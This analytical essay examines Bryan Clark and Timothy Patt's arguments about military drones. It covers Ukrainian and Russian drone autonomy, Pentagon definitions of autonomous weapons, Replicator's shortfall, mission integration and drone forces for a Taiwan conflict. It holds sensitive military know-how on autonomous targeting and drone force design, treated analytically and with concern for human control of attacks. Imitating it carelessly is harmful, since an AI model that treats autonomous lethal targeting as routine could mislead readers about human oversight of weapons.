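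Russia may have gone further. Stepanenko relayed a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert's report of a drone that finds and selects its own targets and strikes them without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025, in test groups of two to six. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia's V2U came closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS wrote that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement fits the other evidence better, but given the Russian tests, such drones are better described as rare than absent.

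### Clark's "end-game seeker" and the decision to attack

Clark most recently discussed onboard autonomy in the 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, where he imagined a drone losing both Starlink and GPS about 10 kilometres from a well-defended target. It would then need an "end-game seeker", or some other way to steer itself for the last couple of minutes, which he thought developers could provide fairly cheaply. This is another example of the messy middle, with the automated part moved to the end of the flight.

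The gap is larger than Clark made it sound. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs six minutes to fly 10 kilometres, and the target lock that Lee described covers only the last kilometre. For the other nine, the drone has to navigate without satellites, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images. Some long-range Ukrainian drones already do this, according to CSIS. But the operators of one of the most successful, the Lyutyi, still flew the final approach mainly by hand when Bondar was writing.

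The length of the gap also affects who chooses the target. An operator can select a fuel depot before the drone takes off, and the depot will still be there when the link fails. A truck may move several kilometres in six minutes, so the drone would have to search for one by itself. The operator would then have approved a type of target in a certain area instead of a particular vehicle. Clark did not discuss this difference in the conversation.

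It matters under American policy whether the pilot or the drone selects the target. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that pursues a truck its pilot has locked on to falls outside that definition, because the pilot selected the truck. A drone that looks for trucks itself is harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the Pentagon also lets semi-autonomous weapons attack a "discrete group of potential targets", and that it is unclear how officials interpret the phrase.

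Clark has said little since 2024 about where he would draw this line. He moderated Hudson Institute's *Fully Exploiting Autonomous Military Systems*, a discussion with executives from defence technology companies. In its announcement, the institute criticized the US military for being slow to "take operators out of the decision-making loop", though it called some of the Pentagon's concerns about reliability legitimate. That criticism goes further than the 2022 article, in which the operator's decision to attack was part of what made the Switchblade a good model.

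The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* makes a serious case that, during a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system shoot within fractions of a second. The argument is strongest for defence, where the targets are incoming drones, and much weaker for drones that hunt vehicles or people, since a mistake there may kill civilians.

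McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. The Ukrainian evidence gives her concern some support. Companies and officials told Bondar that they wanted people to keep control of attacks, but the Sky Sentinel crews aim by hand because the automatic mode works badly. If poor performance is a large part of why operators stay in charge, better software will make their role less secure, with or without jamming.

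## What do Clark and Patt think US forces should learn?

Clark and Patt think US forces should learn more from how Ukraine fits drones into its operations than from how many it builds. They advise starting with drones that already exist, accepting their limits and changing tactics to suit them.

In 2022, Clark and Patt complained that most American drones were either highly automated, like the Global Hawk, or remotely piloted, like the Reaper. They thought the Navy was struggling to field uncrewed ships and submarines because it wanted them to be too independent of human operators. They urged the Pentagon to adopt the partly automated "messy middle" instead. They gave this advice in one closing paragraph, without saying how many drones to buy or who should work out how to use them. Clark addressed both questions in his October 2023 testimony on Replicator.

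### Adaptability or mass

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, had presented Replicator as a source of "attritable mass", meaning large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose. Clark saw little evidence that the Pentagon could field thousands of useful drones in two years. The Pentagon had bought so few drones that manufacturers had little reason to expand, and some companies that built factories anyway had lost money or left the business.

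He thought production was the smaller problem, though. China is close to the likely battlefield, has no worldwide commitments and can prepare specifically to fight US forces. Clark argued that it could field targets more cheaply, and in greater numbers, than the United States could hit them, so a US military that competed only on numbers would always be catching up.

Clark wanted to make US forces harder to predict. In what he called "system destruction warfare", Chinese planners work out which combinations of ships, aircraft and networks US forces will probably use, then build weapons to attack the weak points. Using drones as extra sensors or missile stores for crewed ships and aircraft makes this planning easier, because crewed units keep to standard formations and procedures. Clark wanted drones to be independent parts of a "system of systems", a group of separate vehicles, sensors, weapons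 and software that do a task together. Commanders could keep recombining the parts into new effects chains, each running from a sensor through a commander to a weapon or jammer.

Three kinds of sensor, two command posts and four kinds of weapon make 24 possible chains if they can all work together, and adding a fifth kind of weapon makes 30. But if all 30 depend on the same radio network, an enemy could stop them all by jamming it.

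Clark told Congress that Ukraine's goal in fielding drones was this kind of adaptability "rather than mass". He added that drones had given Ukraine ways to attack and to direct fire that Russia often could not anticipate or counter. In this passage, he cited only an NPR story from August 2023 for what the drones had achieved, and gave no source for his claim about Ukraine's goal.

### The warehouse

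Clark used the example of a parcel company's regional hub to explain how the Pentagon should bring in drones. The hub receives, sorts and sends on parcels, while their number, sizes and deadlines keep changing. The company can introduce robots there in two ways.

The company can try to replace its workers. Engineers study what a worker does, then build a robot that can go to a shelf, recognize an item and pick it up. The hub's routine stays the same, but the robot has to do everything the worker did. According to Clark, efforts to build such versatile robots had failed to produce mature, useful systems, mainly because the software was not robust enough. Costs would also rise in step with output, since the company would need another expensive robot for each increase in capacity.

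The company can instead reorganize the work. Finding items takes time, so simple robotic carts bring the shelves to a person, who recognizes and picks up the items. A central computer only has to tell the carts where to go. Extra carts make each worker more productive, so Clark expected costs to rise more slowly than output. When a better robot becomes available, the company can divide the tasks again.

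Clark thought the Pentagon was trying to replace human crews with drones. The Air Force and Navy wanted large drones with the endurance, speed and defences of crewed aircraft and ships. He suggested that the Air Force use its planned combat drones to jam the enemy from close range, instead of expecting them to evade defences and drop weapons. Jamming would not require such a sophisticated aircraft.

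The comparison leaves out the enemy. A parcel company owns its building, and nobody is trying to jam the link between its computer and its carts. Dividing a job among simple machines makes each one easier to build, but the machines have to communicate more. A force organized this way could have the weakness Clark and Patt saw in Russia's Orlan-10, which needed constant contact with its operators.

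### Mission integration

In *Unalone and Unafraid*, Patt and Clark turned the idea into a process they call mission integration, which combines available systems to solve a commander's current problem. The Pentagon, by contrast, usually predicts a future war, writes requirements for new equipment and spends years developing it.

Patt and Clark divide the process into six functions. A commander, such as the head of US forces in the Pacific, defines a pressing problem. Analysts assess solutions that use new tactics and available technology. Officials obtain the vehicles and equipment for a prototype, and software developers connect the parts. An office funds the work and, if the experiments succeed, approves the requirements so that the military can buy more. Units then try the prototype in the field and help refine it. In his testimony, Clark said these functions should run in parallel, with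 each informing the others.

A diagram in the testimony applies the process to hunting a submarine. Seabed sensors detect the submarine, and an MQ-9B drone drops floating sonar buoys to track it. An uncrewed ship with a towed sonar then follows it while the crew of a P-8A patrol aircraft directs the operation. Either the P-8A or another MQ-9B can attack. If the seabed sensors are missing, small uncrewed boats with towed sonars can search instead.

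Connecting all this is largely a software problem. Clark compared it with the iPhone, for which Apple publishes the interfaces that outside developers have to use. But Apple had about a dozen versions of one phone to support, while the US military has tens of thousands of existing systems and hundreds of new drones. Even 10,000 existing systems and 100 drones make a million possible pairings. Clark therefore rejected the Pentagon's assumption that everything would eventually connect to everything else. He would connect only the combinations that had proved useful.

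Patt and Clark proposed an Innovation Office with its own budget and the power to approve requirements. Two new kinds of programme manager would support it. "DevOps" managers, named after the software industry's practice of combining development with operations, would hire contractors and move money to pay for experiments. "Ecosystem" managers would control the interfaces between vehicles and software. The armed services would keep their existing process for crewed ships and other long-term investments. For Replicator, Clark suggested a quicker route, based on a Senate bill, that divided the work among three Pentagon officials.

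The process still starts several levels above the people who fly drones, whereas in Ukraine front-line crews can report directly to manufacturers. Patt and Clark's proposed reforms include feedback from users, but most concern budgets and managers in Washington.

### What Ukraine's numbers show

Ukraine has pursued mass as well as adaptability. In December 2023, two months after Clark's testimony, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of a million drones for 2024. Ukraine made about 2 million that year, and in October 2024 Zelensky said it could make 4 million a year. Clark may have been right about Ukraine's priorities when he testified, but "rather than mass" soon became a poor description of them.

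Losses explain much of this. At the 2023 hearing, Paul Scharre cited Ukrainian losses of 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, 3,000 drones would last nine days. The comparison is rough because many of Ukraine's drones were cheap quadcopters, while some Replicator drones were larger and more expensive. But a force can't recombine drones it lost in the first weeks.

The case for adaptability is also strong. In Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war*, Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers argue that Ukraine's real advantage is how quickly it changes its drones. Crews report problems to manufacturers, who improve the drones within days or weeks. McInnis and Shepers have a commercial interest in this view because they run a company that brings Ukrainian drone technology to American and other buyers. The heavy jamming near Pokrovsk is better evidence. Units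 there could fly only fibre-optic drones, so a large stock of radio-controlled ones would have been of little use to them.

Patt and Clark's own report partly resolves the dispute. They write that the adaptability drones provide "depends on scale", because a small fleet cannot serve many effects chains at once or keep fighting for long. More types of drone give commanders more choices, and more drones of each type let them use several at once and replace losses. The testimony made this point less well because it set adaptability against mass. Its better point was that the Pentagon should decide what to do with drones before buying thousands of them.

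### Replicator and the programmes that followed

Replicator missed its target. The Pentagon had planned to field "multiple thousands" of drones by August 2025, but according to Responsible Statecraft, the Congressional Research Service found that only hundreds had arrived by then. The exact number is secret. Even if Replicator delivered close to 1,000 drones in two years, that would be fewer than the 5,500 or so that Ukraine made on an average day in 2024.

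Some officials described the result more favourably. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said the programme was on track when he left a few months before the deadline. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had put thousands more drones on contract. That is real progress, but the Pentagon had originally promised to field the drones within two years, not just order them. Supporters quoted in WTMA's *Trump Pushes Massive Drone Surge Despite Replicator Issues* (2025) said Replicator was forcing a long-overdue change in how the military buys weapons.

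The reasons for the shortfall only partly support Clark. He had correctly doubted that industry could deliver thousands of drones in time, but he had also said that production was not the main problem. WJBC lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays as causes. People familiar with the programme also said that the military had struggled to work out how to use some of the drones in the field. Mission integration is meant to solve this last problem, but the others would have slowed any plan, including Clark's.

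The Pentagon moved Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also returned to seeking drones in large numbers, asking industry in December 2025 for more than 300,000 small attack drones over four rounds of buying, starting with 30,000 at about $5,000 each.

That month, US Central Command announced a squadron of LUCAS drones in the Middle East. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and is modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used heavily against Ukraine. Central Command said in early 2026 that it had used such drones in combat against Iran. The United States followed Clark's advice to start with existing technology by copying a design that already worked, though it still had to build the drone.

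A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026) said that Congress had provided $5 billion for uncrewed maritime systems, including $3.6 billion for surface vessels, and that the Navy had put its scattered drone programmes under one acquisition executive. This arrangement resembles Patt and Clark's Innovation Office, but an executive who buys drones will not necessarily work out how to combine them with the rest of the fleet.

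In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the Navy still had to improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). Three months later the Navy announced a centre to train sailors and test new technology (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*). Clark had asked for more experiments involving the people who will use the equipment.

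The Navy has gone against another of his main points. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that in October 2026 the Navy sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier's strike group for the first time. As the title suggests, drones that take orders from a single ship may become useless if the enemy sinks it.

Clark had argued against teaming crewed and uncrewed units after Hudson ran wargames for the Navy. He told Fabey, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, that it doesn't use the advantages of either. A stealthy submarine, for example, can stay hidden beside a drone only if the drone is equally hard to detect. A drone with that much stealth and enough range would be expensive, so the Navy could not buy many or afford to lose them. But he accepted that an uncrewed ship could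 carry extra missiles for a carrier group.

### From Ukraine to Taiwan

The war in Ukraine is mostly a land war, and drone crews can drive to the front. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but Guam, the nearest US territory with large bases, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Most of the important drones in Ukraine could not travel that far. Clark says small ships also lack the endurance to cross oceans for deployments.

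Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea is a closer comparison. Clark wrote in *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* that Ukraine had lost its navy but used uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles to push Russia's fleet to the far side of Crimea and reopen shipping lanes. Clare (2025) similarly found in *A Navy of Necessity* that Ukraine had forced the fleet onto the defensive by mid-2023 and resumed grain exports by sea. Clare writes that uncrewed boats played a critical part in this, but also stresses that they extended the reach of Ukraine's anti-ship weapons and that Russia kept developing countermeasures.

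Taiwan could copy this more easily than the United States because, like Ukraine, it would be defending its own coast. In an August 2026 article on CIMSEC's *Drones/Unmanned* page, Joseph Hanacek and Josh Richards urge Taiwan to learn from Ukraine's cheap drones. They point to Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with drones built from off-the-shelf parts.

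Clark would deal with the problem of distance by keeping drones near the likely battlefield before a war starts. He supports Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, who has called for "hedge forces", groups of units built for one unlikely but very dangerous situation. Clark would design the main fleet for most of the Navy's work and use these forces for the 5 percent of problems that would overstretch it. They would consist mainly of drones and operate from allied bases. The Navy would not have to send drones back and forth across the Pacific, but allies would have to agree, and the bases would be within reach of Chinese missiles. Clark notes that China has the world's largest rocket force.

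In a war over Taiwan, US planners envision a "hellscape" in which drone boats, undersea vehicles and loitering munitions attack Chinese troop transports in the strait. Clark expects these attacks to slow the ships and help US and allied forces find them, so that submarines, aircraft and other ships can sink them with missiles and torpedoes. He does not think the attacks could stop an invasion alone. This is a more modest claim than Ukraine's success might suggest, but it is reasonable because China's navy is much stronger than Russia's Black Sea Fleet. International Policy Digest's *Ukraine’s Naval War Offers a Stark Warning for the U.S. Navy* acknowledges the same difference but still argues for large numbers of expendable missile vessels in the first week of a war.

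Clark also wants uncrewed missile vessels. Based on Hudson's wargames and modelling, he recommends 16 to 32 missiles on each. A vessel with more would be easier to detect, and an enemy would think it worth firing several salvos at. One with fewer would often need to coordinate its attack with others, which is difficult when communications are poor. Clark is willing to accept a larger, more expensive drone so that it can fight with less help, which partly answers the problem with the warehouse comparison.

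These forces would still need people nearby. Clark proposes small crewed warships, called corvettes, to help command, maintain and protect the drones. This is consistent with his opposition to using drones as extensions of crewed ships, because the corvettes would support a force made up mostly of drones.
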